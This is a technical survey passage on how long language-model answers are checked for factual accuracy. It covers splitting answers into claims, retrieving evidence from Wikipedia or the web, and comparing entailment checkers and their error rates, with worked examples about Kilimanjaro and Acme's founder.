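Hu, Long and Wang (2025), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, try to explain why some studies report gains from splitting and others losses. They classify the errors that splitting introduces, which include missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning. According to *TriQua*, they found that splitting can hurt results on short claims when the checker is strong, because the extractor's errors carry over into the verdict. This fits RefChecker's results, in which GPT-4 gained much less from splitting than the smaller checkers did.

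Two other studies also found limited benefits from splitting. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while checking took two to four times as much computation. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results only when each piece came with its own matching evidence. When the checker saw the same evidence for every piece, splitting didn't reliably help and sometimes made the results worse.

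An evaluator must also choose how finely to split the output. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but it also implies that California exists. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) shows that checkers do not always perform best on the smallest claims.

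In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared several extractors on six test sets. They trained their own extractor, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with rewards for both well-formed claims and correct verdicts.

| Method | Average claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp, which decides whether to split | 1.7 | 65.9 |
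| Magomere and colleagues' extractor | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 65.5 |

The two methods in the middle did best. This doesn't prove that eight claims is the right number, since the texts varied in length and DyDecomp used a different checker from the others. When Magomere and colleagues trained their extractor only to get verdicts right, it learned to extract fewer claims. Its score then rose on a test set similar to its training data and fell on a different one, so an extractor tuned to one checker may not work well elsewhere.

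No splitting method worked well on very long answers. Magomere and colleagues reprint results from *Decomposition Dilemmas* for answers by Microsoft's Copilot. FActScore's prompt produced 73 claims per answer, and the verdicts on whole answers had a balanced accuracy of 50.2% (guessing gives 50%). VeriScore produced 28 claims per answer and reached 52.2%. Magomere and colleagues' own best result on these answers was 56.3%.

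*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only the sentences that seem to need it. It draws a graph of each sentence, with links between related people, places and things. If the graph is in one piece and no two items are more than three links apart, ElementCheck judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it checks each link separately, then rewrites any unresolved parts as new claims and searches again.

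On 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, ElementCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 57.1% with three labels, compared with 51.8% for VeriScore. With two labels, supported and not supported, the methods did not differ significantly. The graph itself added little to accuracy, since the two-label result was within a point of the graph's when Wang and colleagues chose the same share of sentences at random for detailed checking. The main benefit was fewer second searches, with the share of sentences that needed one falling from 58.6% to 21.4% without any loss of balanced accuracy.

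### Common faults and their effect on the score

Most of the examples in this table come from the prompts in *TriQua*.

| Fault | Example | Effect on factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | "The update could potentially fix the bug" becomes "The update fixes the bug" | Falls if the stronger claim lacks support |
| Lost date | "Alice played for Team B in 2008" becomes "Alice played for Team B" | Rises if the date was wrong, because nobody checks it |
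| Unresolved pronoun | "She discovered radium" stays as it is | Usually falls, because the search doesn't know whom to look for |
| Duplicate | (Ronaldo, played for, Corinthians) appears twice | Moves towards the label of the repeated claim |
| Invented claim | "She discovered radium" becomes "Marie Curie discovered radium in 1898" | Rises or falls because of a date that the output never gave |
| Omitted claim | The wrong year for "I Ran" is missing from the triples | Rises from 67% to 100% |
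| Opinion treated as fact | "This is the best approach" | Falls, because reference texts rarely settle an opinion |

These faults can raise or lower the score. Suppose the output includes the sentence "Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there," and the extractor lists the club twice. With one of the three claims wrong, precision should be 67%, but the duplicate raises it to 75% if the error is in a trophy and lowers it to 50% if the error is in the club.

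When splitting faults are few and varied, their effect on an average score can be small. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 randomly chosen splits that found faults in 11. Five slightly changed the meaning, three left a segment only partly split, two left a reference unresolved, and one contained an uninformative claim. None invented or omitted anything. Correcting the 11 faulty splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

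Faults that occur in every text are more serious, because averaging doesn't remove them. Magomere and colleagues had three annotators rate claims without knowing which method had produced them. The claims from FActScore's prompt covered the content of the sentences well but overlapped in almost every sentence. Some were trivial, such as the claim that "12 Feb. 2025" is a date, and trivial claims can inflate the score.

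### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to give the extractor more context and tell it what to leave out. VeriScore gives the extractor three sentences before the target sentence and one after it. It uses a single prompt to request verifiable claims, with the times and places they need, or a statement that the sentence contains none. This excludes opinions and resolves most pronouns in one step. The drawback is that a claim with several details fails if any one of them is wrong, as in the France example. TriQua's separate qualifiers are meant to avoid this, since a wrong date makes only one unit wrong and the rest of the claim can still count as supported.

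Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, works in stages. It processes an answer one sentence at a time, using the question and nearby sentences as context.

1. **Selection.** A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It removes the unverifiable parts, or drops the sentence if nothing is left.
2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. If the context settles the meaning, it rewrites the sentence. If not, it drops the sentence.
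3. **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own. It puts inferred details in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

One Claimify example for the second stage is a sentence stating that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B". This could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If the context mentions that Company A makes solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would choose the second meaning. If the context describes both companies only as "environmental pioneers", readers can't tell which meaning is intended, and Claimify leaves the sentence out.

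Leaving out an ambiguous statement avoids attributing a claim to the output that it may not have made. However, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. An output with many vague sentences could then score well on only a few claims, so an evaluator should report how many sentences the extractor dropped.

Even the first stage, deciding which sentences contain factual claims, requires judgment. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people do this for 6,490 sentences. In the first practice round, their agreement was only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.72 after practice and discussion.

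Adding context to a claim, which researchers call *decontextualisation*, can also add too much. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", a claim taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. On its own, the claim might seem false if Smith opposes regulation in other areas. Adding the podcast and its subject fixes this, but the claim then also states that the podcast was about electric vehicles. If that detail is wrong, the claim will fail even if it describes Smith's views correctly.

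Gunjal and Durrett's Molecular Facts (2024) and Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze's DnDScore (2025) both try to limit this problem. According to *TriQua*, they mainly clarify which person or thing a claim is about and add as little else as possible. This suits a biography, where the main risk is confusing two people with the same name. It helps less when the missing information is a date or condition, which VeriScore and TriQua try to keep.

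Metropolitansky and Larson propose judging whether a claim has enough context by testing whether more context would change the verdict. The evaluator writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, then searches for evidence for each version separately. If only one version has support, the missing context mattered. If the verdicts agree, the shorter claim is usually good enough. For example, "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" doesn't name the court, but a search will find the right one.

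An extracted claim can get the same verdict as its fuller version even when it leaves out necessary context. For example, an extractor might reduce a sentence about Stephen Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the checker would label the claim entailed. The full version would be entailed too, but by evidence about Stephen Miller. To catch such cases, the test also checks whether the evidence for the short claim supports the full one.

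## Finding the passages that bear on each claim

Once the extractor has split the output into claims, the evaluator needs the part of the reference corpus that bears on each one. If the reference is a short document, the checker can read all of it for every claim. Wikipedia is too long for that, so a search picks out a few passages and the checker judges the claim using only those. If the search misses the relevant passage, the checker usually labels a true claim neutral, as in the Kilimanjaro example, and the final score doesn't show that this happened.

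### From a triple to ten passages

The test of *TriQua* on ChatGPT's biographies shows the procedure in a simple form, because every person in it has a Wikipedia article.

1. Download the person's article and cut it into chunks.
2. Join the parts of the claim into one string, qualifiers included. The triple (Andrew Fire, award received, Nobel Prize for Physiology or Medicine) with the year as a qualifier becomes "Andrew Fire award received Nobel Prize for Physiology or Medicine time 2006".
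3. Rank the chunks with a *reranker*, a model that estimates how relevant a passage is to a query.
4. Give the ten highest-ranked chunks to the checker.

A reranker is too slow to score millions of passages for every claim, so a larger corpus needs a quicker first search. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) combine two searches, each returning at most 40 passages. The first, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. The second converts the query and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can match "was born in" with "a native of". Each passage then gets 1/(60 + rank) points from each search that returns it, where the top passage has rank 0. A passage in tenth place in both searches gets 2/69, or about 0.029, and so ranks above one that comes first in one search but is missing from the other,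 which gets 1/60, or about 0.017. A reranker can then reorder the combined results, and the checker receives at most eight passages.

Reranking seems worthwhile. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, tested it on 500 claims taken from scientific papers, so that the paper was certain to support each claim. Adding a reranker raised accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points in all ten combinations of five checkers and two kinds of search. It made no consistent difference on claims from real peer reviews of such papers, where the right label is often debatable.

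The wording of the query also matters. A full claim makes a specific query, but if the claim is false, the query contains the mistake. A search for "Kilimanjaro located in Kenya" may favour passages about Kenya over the one that places the mountain in Tanzania. Saeed and Razniewski search only for the subject's name, so the text they are testing cannot influence which passages are retrieved, but the search may return pages on the right subject that never mention the claim. Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues (2025), in *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, use a prompt with 13 instructions to have GPT-4o write search terms for each claim, then look for a Wikipedia page whose title matches exactly.

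Short passages can lose the context needed to understand them. A sentence that begins "She won" is little use without the previous sentence that names her. Anschütz and colleagues therefore work out what the pronouns on a page refer to before they split it into sentences. Longer passages keep more context but include more irrelevant text. Increasing the number of passages kept, usually called *k*, makes it more likely that the right one is included but also gives the checker more text to misread.

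### One article, a whole corpus or the web

Searching one known article is the easiest option because there are few chunks to rank and little risk of finding evidence about someone else with the same name. However, it only works if the subject has an article that covers the claim. *TriQua* leaves wider searches to future work.

Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much harder the task becomes in a large corpus. They used 293 claims from three datasets, namely FEVER, a sequel to FEVER with deliberately difficult claims, and AVeriTeC, which collects real-world claims with evidence from the web. A 9-billion-parameter model checked the claims first against small stores of evidence picked out by human annotators, with 46 and 52 passages for the two Wikipedia-based sets, and then against the full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages. With the full collections, accuracy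 fell by 17 to 29 points, and the model received all the evidence for fewer of the Wikipedia claims.

Web search covers the most subjects. SAFE, a 2024 method by Wei, Yang and colleagues, kept FActScore's claim-by-claim check but searched Google instead of Wikipedia, as does VeriScore. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VERIFASTSCORE* that an average answer in their sample had 14 sentences and 23 claims, so VeriScore needed 23 searches and 37 model calls, and took about 100 seconds.

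VeriFastScore searches once per sentence, before splitting the answer into claims. It pools the results, and a single model call then extracts and checks every claim. At the prices used in the VeriFastScore paper, the searches for 1,000 answers cost $10.50, compared with $17.25 for VeriScore. Search time per answer fell from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds, and extraction and checking time from 83.0 to 9.5 seconds. Searching took a fifth of VeriScore's running time but takes more than half of VeriFastScore's, so any further speed-up has to come largely from the search.

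The two methods often find different pages. Only 17% of the web addresses from VeriScore's searches also appeared in the sentence-level results, although about 60% of claims had at least one address in common. The scores for individual answers still had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. The same model reached 0.87 when given evidence from claim-level searches, but that test included additional data, so the search may not explain the whole difference.

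*FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search to save money. The number of supported claims per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, and the number of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. The paper concludes that the change had very little impact. That is probably fair for ranking models, but a correlation would not show whether one method gave consistently lower scores than the other.

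Checkers that search the web also differ in how much of each page they read. VeriFastScore uses the short snippets that a search engine displays, which may end before the relevant text. In Rajendhran and colleagues' example, an answer states that Magna Carta limited unjust taxes. One snippet lists the charter's promises but ends with "limitations on ...", just before the word that would settle the claim. Another snippet happens to include the word "taxation", but an evaluator can't rely on finding one that does.

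The alternative is to download the pages. Wang and colleagues include a version of ElementCheck that does this, inspired by FaStFact, a 2025 method by Wan and colleagues. This version takes the full text of five pages, splits it into chunks and keeps the best five. Saeed and Razniewski also download whole pages, and use a snippet only when a site blocks the download.

| Method | Where it searches | Query | What the checker reads |
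|---|---|---|---|
| *TriQua* | The subject's Wikipedia article | The claim with its qualifiers | 10 chunks |
| Saeed and Razniewski, first stage | Wikipedia | The subject's name | The whole article |
| Saeed and Razniewski, second stage | 133 approved sites | The subject's name | Up to 3 pages |
| Anschütz and colleagues | Wikipedia | Search terms written by GPT-4o | 4 sentences per claim |
| Pavlíček and colleagues, basic version | Wikipedia or archived web pages | The claim | Up to 8 passages |
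| VeriScore | Google | The claim | Results for that claim |
| VeriFastScore | Google | Each sentence | Pooled snippets for the whole answer |
| ElementCheck | The web | Each sentence | 10 snippets, or 5 chunks from full pages |

### What a missed passage does to the score

Suppose an output contains 100 claims and the corpus supports 90 of them, but the search finds the supporting passage for only 80% of those 90. The checker then sees support for 72 claims. It has no way to tell the other 18 from claims that the corpus doesn't support, so it should label them neutral. Measured precision is at most 72%, although the true figure is 90%. In general:

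measured precision ≤ (share of claims that the corpus supports) × (share of those for which the search finds the support)

This assumes that the checker never labels an unsupported claim as entailed. If it sometimes does, the two errors partly cancel out, and the score may look accurate even though some claims are mislabeled.

Missed passages can also distort comparisons. Suppose 90% of a model's claims about famous people are supported, and so are 90% of its claims about obscure people. If the search finds 95% of the evidence for the famous people and 70% for the obscure ones, the model will score 85.5% and 63%, and the difference would look like a gap in the model's knowledge.

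If the search misses the passage that contradicts a false claim, such as "Kilimanjaro is in Kenya", the claim becomes neutral instead of contradicted. Precision stays the same, because neither label counts as support, but the output appears to contain fewer false claims.

To find out how much the search matters, the evaluator can rerun the neutral claims with a larger *k* or the full article and count how many labels change. If 15 of the neutral claims in the first example became entailed, precision would rise from 72% to 87%, and the search would account for more than half of the shortfall. If hardly any labels changed with the full article, the claims still labeled neutral would more likely be facts the article doesn't contain.

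Raising *k* alone is a weak test. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a study of how AI systems search stored memories, found that widening a search helps little when the ranking barely separates the needed passages from the rest. For example, raising *k* from 10 chunks to 20 might change nothing because the right chunk is ranked 200th.

A checker may do worse with the full article than with selected passages. In Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o4-mini recognised 86.6% of the supported claims when given the whole paper and 90.4% when given passages from the best search. The whole-paper test left out papers that were too long for the model. It is therefore worth having people read a sample of the claims whose labels changed.

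A checker can't read all of Wikipedia or the web, but the evaluator can test its search on claims whose evidence is already known. Pavlíček and colleagues did this with their small stores, where the basic search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The search had found complete evidence for 33 of these, so a better search would not have helped with them.

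### Claims that need several passages

Some claims can be confirmed only by combining several passages from the corpus. Pavlíček and colleagues give the made-up claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". To confirm it, the checker needs one passage stating that Mira founded Acme, another that Mira was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is in France. The third has almost no words in common with the claim, so a single search could easily miss it. If a search finds each passage 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will find both passages for a two-passage claim 64% of the time and all three for this one about 51% of the time.

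Searches that miss needed passages often miss only one. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) examined 2,758 answers that a question-answering system got wrong by a strict word-matching standard. For 1,248 of them, the system had not read all the paragraphs it needed, and in 1,047 of those cases it had missed just one.

Ranking each passage separately is part of the problem, because the top few may all repeat the same fact. In *Causal Memory Policy*, a method that took account of the passages it had already chosen found much more of the required evidence than a reranker did. Anschütz and colleagues use a simple version of this idea, choosing four sentences that are relevant to the claim but differ from one another.

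Another approach is to search in steps. A system can first search for Acme's founder, find "Mira", and then search for Mira's birthplace. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent for the whole job of checking long research reports. The agent can search the web repeatedly for each statement and has access to the surrounding text and the original task.

Pavlíček and colleagues' results suggest that extra searching is not a reliable fix. They compared a single search with several step-by-step methods and an agent. With the small stores, the step-by-step methods and the agent used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain in accuracy, and none recovered the accuracy lost in the full collections. In a later run under more stable conditions, one method gained one to four points by having the model check after each search whether the evidence was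 sufficient and, if not, identify what was missing. All the tests used one fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the extra searches.

### Wrong, conflicting and copied evidence

A search can also return a passage about the wrong person, place or thing. A search for "Dresden", for example, may return a page about the town in Maine instead of the German city. If the evaluator searches by name alone and checks a whole article against the result, one wrong page can make the label of every claim unreliable. Rajendhran and colleagues reviewed 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand and found a labelling error rate of 8.5%. About three quarters of the errors were claims wrongly marked as supported, often because the evidence concerned a similar person or thing in another time or place. Adding a date, place or profession to the query should reduce these errors, if the output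 supplies that detail.

Passages about the right subject sometimes disagree. Rajendhran and colleagues found that a Google search could return both support and contradiction for the same claim, which caused labels to flip. A common reason is that a page is out of date, and ranking does not solve this. In *Causal Memory Policy*, six models used to compare meanings ranked the current fact above an outdated one in only 46–56% of pairs, which is about chance. The evaluator should therefore keep the passages' dates and show the checker both sides, but it must still decide how to combine them into one label.

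The hardest case to detect is a web page that repeats the model's error. Language models now write a good deal of what is online, including encyclopedias such as xAI's Grokipedia. If a model gives a false birthplace and such a page contains the same error, the checker will correctly find that the page supports the claim, and precision will rise. Running more searches may only turn up more copies of the error.

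Saeed and Razniewski reduce this risk with a list of approved sites, and they also block social media and the AI search engine Perplexity. But even an approved site may publish a mistake that began with a language model. When a claim is important, the evaluator can look for a page older than the model or trace the claim back to an original document.

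## Labelling each claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral

After the search finds evidence for each claim, a checker labels the claim. The checker can be a small model trained for entailment or a general language model with written instructions. The choice matters because two checkers with the same overall accuracy can give the same output very different scores.

### Two kinds of checker

A small *entailment classifier* takes the evidence and the claim, computes a probability for each label, and returns the most probable one. RoBERTa-NLI, one of the checkers that Hu and colleagues tested, was trained on labelled pairs, including those from Bowman and colleagues and from FEVER. These classifiers are fast and need little compute, but they can process only a short text at a time, so Hu and colleagues split long references into pieces of around 200 tokens.

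A *prompted language model* takes instructions, the evidence and the claim as input and outputs the label. RefChecker's prompt also includes the user's question, definitions of the three labels and an instruction to answer in one word. A large model can process a whole document at once, and the evaluator can change the rules by editing the prompt, but each claim costs more to check.

Some checkers fall between the two. MiniCheck 7B is a language model fine-tuned on about 35,000 entailment examples, and it labels each claim only as supported or not supported by the evidence. In 2026 several companies also released *decision models*, which answer a question by assigning a probability to each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text.

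### Merging labels from several passages

If the checker reads the evidence one passage at a time, it may give the same claim different labels. RefChecker's annotators combined these labels by marking a claim as entailed if at least one passage supported it, contradicted if none supported it and at least one conflicted with it, and neutral otherwise.

One good source is enough to support a claim, but one contradicted claim makes the whole response contradicted, because a text is right only if all its parts are. The same rule applies to a claim with several parts. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks clinical claims against quotations from medical guidelines, has its judge answer "contradicted" if the quotation conflicts with any point in the claim, even if it supports the rest.

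The annotators' rule can mislabel a claim when no single passage is enough to support it. In the earlier example about Acme's founder, each of the three passages is neutral on its own, so the merged label is neutral, even though the passages together entail the claim.

The rule also makes an unsupported claim more likely to be labelled entailed as the classifier reads more passages. Suppose the classifier has a 2% chance of wrongly finding support in each passage, independently of the others. If it reads 20 passages for an unsupported claim, it will label that claim entailed about a third of the time.

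The rule can also mislabel claims when passages conflict. If one web page wrongly dates the first ascent of Kilimanjaro to 1887 and nine others give 1889, the rule labels "1887" as entailed.

### Weighing conflicting evidence

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rule with a probability calculation. Every claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and every passage from a trusted source with a 99% chance. A model estimates how likely each passage is to entail or contradict the claim. The calculation combines these estimates into a probability that the claim is true, and the claim counts as supported if that probability is above 50%.

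In one FactReasoner example, one passage entails the claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages are certainly true, the weight for "true" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for "false" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The claim's probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Allowing for the 1% chance that a passage is wrong raises it to 0.32. RefChecker's rule would label this claim entailed, while FactReasoner counts it as unsupported.

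A third passage then contradicts the second one without mentioning the claim. This makes the second passage less believable and raises the claim's probability to 0.59, so the claim now counts as supported.

Marinescu and colleagues report that the method correctly identifies considerably more supported claims than prompted checkers do. However, the system removes duplicate passages but might miss a reworded copy. If a reworded copy of the first passage in the two-passage example also had a probability of 0.8, the claim's probability would rise from 0.32 to 0.64 without any new information. A probability near 0.5 can also mean either that the passages conflict or that none of them mentions the claim.

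### Accuracy and macro-F1 in RefChecker's comparison

Hu and colleagues tested their checkers on the roughly 11,000 human-labelled triples. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why accuracy alone can mislead. Each cell gives accuracy, then macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally.

| Checker | Zero context | Accurate context | Average of all three settings |
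|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier built on Mistral 7B | 75.2 / 72.0 | 86.5 / 62.9 | 81.3 / 60.8 |
| AlignScore | 73.4 / 70.3 | 84.3 / 57.7 | 78.9 / 59.5 |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 74.1 / 69.9 | 77.3 / 51.1 | 76.6 / 55.9 |
| GPT-4 | 67.5 / 66.1 | 80.2 / 57.8 | 74.8 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted with three examples | 56.7 / 56.2 | 84.5 / 44.1 | 74.2 / 45.9 |
| Claude 2 | 43.4 / 42.9 | 72.2 / 40.9 | 52.0 / 36.6 |

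The better checkers labelled 75–81% of triples correctly on average, but their macro-F1 was only about 60 because some labels were much more common than others. In accurate context, roughly 85% of the triples were entailed, 9% neutral and 6% contradicted. A checker that labelled every triple entailed would therefore be about 85% accurate, slightly better than AlignScore. Its F1 would be about 92 for entailed claims and zero for the other two labels, giving a macro-F1 of 31.

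Prompted Mistral 7B came closest to this pattern, with high accuracy but low macro-F1 in accurate context. In zero context, where the labels are more evenly spread, accuracy and macro-F1 differed by only a few points for all but one or two checkers.

GPT-4 had lower average accuracy than RoBERTa-NLI but a higher macro-F1, so which was better depends on how much the rarer labels matter. They matter a great deal here because the check is meant to find unsupported claims.

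### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models and MiniCheck 7B on examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, with each claim labelled supported or not supported. They first checked the human labels. Four language models labelled 1,749 examples, and three automated judges reviewed the reasoning wherever a model disagreed with the human label. People then examined the 344 examples in which the model's reasoning had passed the judges' review. They found that the human label was wrong in 117, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly wrong in 68.

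Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples produced ClearFacts, the collection that *TriQua* later used to test splitting. On ClearFacts, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine checkers, although its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked first both times, rose from 76.0 to 86.0. Some of these gains were to be expected, since the procedure only looked for bad labels where a model had disagreed with them. Seo and colleagues warn that the error rate in their filtered sample doesn't apply to the full datasets.

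Adding nine worked examples to the prompt also improved all but one of the language models, and o1 reached 88.7, the best result in the study. The examples probably show a checker how to treat borderline cases that are hard to cover with a general rule.

Eleven of the 14 datasets come from LLM-AggreFact, a public test that MiniCheck's developers introduced. The test measures whether a checker can tell if a document supports a statement, according to its web page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. An early version of that page named the 7-billion-parameter Bespoke-MiniCheck as the best model. By November 2026, decision models held the top five places.

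*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives the standings as of 15 November 2026. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

| Decision model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% |
| Clef | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% |

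Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which their company sells, scored 79.51%. It combines two decision models with a general language model and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The 95% confidence interval for its score is about two points wide, so the order of these six systems means little.

All of them did much better on some datasets than on others. The top five scored 88–89% on LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, but 59–61% on ExpertQA. Bad labels may be part of the reason, since Seo and colleagues found 14 of their 100 ExpertQA examples ambiguous and changed the label of at least seven others.

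Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system with its component models on a sample of 2,992 claims. The last column below shows the factual precision each checker would report for an output whose true precision is 90%, if the checker's error rates stayed the same.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy | Measured precision |
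|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model ("Reader A") | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| General language model ("Reader C") | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 73.8% |
| The combined system | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 76.5% |

The decision model and the language model differ by one point in balanced accuracy but by ten points in measured precision. Both underestimate the output's precision because most of its claims are supported, so wrongly rejecting a few in every hundred of these lowers measured precision more than wrongly accepting some unsupported claims raises it. An evaluator can correct for this only after measuring both error rates on similar claims.

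### When the checker uses its own knowledge

Claude 2's poor result in RefChecker came largely from mislabelling neutral claims. Of the 2,622 triples that people had labelled neutral, Claude 2 labelled 1,830 contradicted, 566 entailed and only 226 neutral. Its instructions were to compare the claim with the reference and not to use its own knowledge.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model's own knowledge. They tested this explanation by hiding the subject or object of a claim wherever it appeared in the reference, which should have made "neutral" the correct label. Of the claims from GPT-4's responses in accurate context, Claude 2 labelled 11% "neutral" and 63% "entailed". It seems to have filled in the missing words from memory. GPT-4 as a checker labelled 53% "neutral", and RoBERTa-NLI 54%.

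The test probably exaggerates the problem. RoBERTa-NLI is a small model with much less knowledge, yet it also gave the wrong label almost half the time, which suggests that the altered text still contained clues. The difference was clearer with the longer references in noisy context, where RoBERTa-NLI answered "neutral" 80% of the time, GPT-4 28% and Claude 2 9%.

Claude 2's own knowledge may not explain all of its "contradicted" labels. A checker can also label a claim "contradicted" when the reference doesn't mention it, on the assumption that the reference would include the fact if it were true.

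Newer models do this much less. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven of them 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, along with the full text of each decision. The results for neutral claims were very different from Claude 2's, but the texts and claims were also different.

| Checker | Labelled entailed | Labelled contradicted | Labelled neutral |
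|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, RefChecker's neutral claims | 21.6% | 69.8% | 8.6% |
| Seven newer models, neutral legal claims | 15.4% | 5.4% | 79.2% |

The largest improvement is in the "contradicted" column, but it doesn't affect factual precision, because contradicted and neutral claims both count as unsupported. Labelling a neutral claim entailed does raise precision, and that error fell by much less. The average depends heavily on Llama 3.3 70B, which labelled 49% of the neutral claims entailed, while the other six models ranged from 4% to 13%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, but it appears to have written the test claims, which may have helped it.

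Demir and Canbaz found that, on the claims at least six models got wrong, the models often relied on legal knowledge. One claim described a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision cited only the section number of the traffic law. Models that knew what the section covers labelled the claim entailed, but the dataset's label is neutral.

The models were not obviously wrong. Entailment depends on what a typical reader would infer, and a New York lawyer might well recognise the section. Seo and colleagues class such cases as ambiguous. In another of their examples, a football report mentions "United" and the claim refers to the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. An evaluator needs to decide how much background knowledge the checker may use, and should give the human annotators the same rule.

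A checker can have more trouble following a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the gold answers to test questions with wrong ones, then asked 13 models to grade answers against them. An answer that matched the new reference should have been marked correct. With random replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. A reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 14 points, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

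The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the grader's existing knowledge, which is good evidence that the models' own knowledge caused the errors. However, the models graded answers against a short reference, so the figures don't give error rates for checking claims against passages.

### Instructions that help

Telling the model more firmly to follow the reference helps, but not enough. In Lee and colleagues' test with random replacements, it reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although it helped when the replacement was plausible. They tried these instructions only on GPT-4o, so it isn't clear how much newer models would benefit.

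Saeed and Razniewski instruct their checker never to treat a missing fact as a refutation, and give three worked examples. To refute a claim that an organisation was "founded in 1850", the evidence must contain an incompatible statement, such as "founded in 1920". They say that a checker without this rule labels too many claims as false.

Another method makes the checker find evidence before it labels a claim. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model split a claim into parts, look for a passage that supports or refutes each part, label the parts, and accept the whole claim only if every part is entailed. In one example, the claim is that charity can be wrong when it has the wrong intentions or perpetuates dependency. The source supports the part about dependency but doesn't mention intentions, so the claim is unsupported.

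On three datasets, these instructions raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.8 points. The gain was about half as large for ordinary language models, which did worse on summaries of interviews. A smaller test added the steps one at a time. Splitting alone lowered average accuracy by almost a point compared with no special instructions. Adding three labels for the parts raised accuracy to almost a point above that baseline, and adding the search for evidence raised it to 2.3 points above. Eliav and colleagues did not directly test whether this stops a model from using its own knowledge, but a person can at least see which passage the model relied on.

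### Hard cases

The made-up claims below return to Kilimanjaro and show some common difficulties.

| Difficulty | Claim | What the article has | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | The mountain is about 5,900 metres high | A height of 5,895 metres | entailed |
| Date | The first ascent took place in the 1880s | A first ascent in 1889 | entailed |
| Negation | The mountain is not in Kenya | It stands wholly in Tanzania | entailed |
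| Partial support | It has three volcanic cones, all extinct | The names of three cones | neutral |
| Several sentences | The first ascent of Africa's highest mountain was in 1889 | The mountain's rank in one sentence, the ascent in another | entailed |

Without the word "about", the height would be harder to label. Seo and colleagues mention a document that gives 1000.3 where the claim gives 1000, and numbers caused the ambiguity in about a tenth of their ambiguous examples. The prompt should therefore state how much rounding is acceptable. Comparing numbers mechanically is risky. Hobbs and Hinson's system had a rule that did this, and it correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

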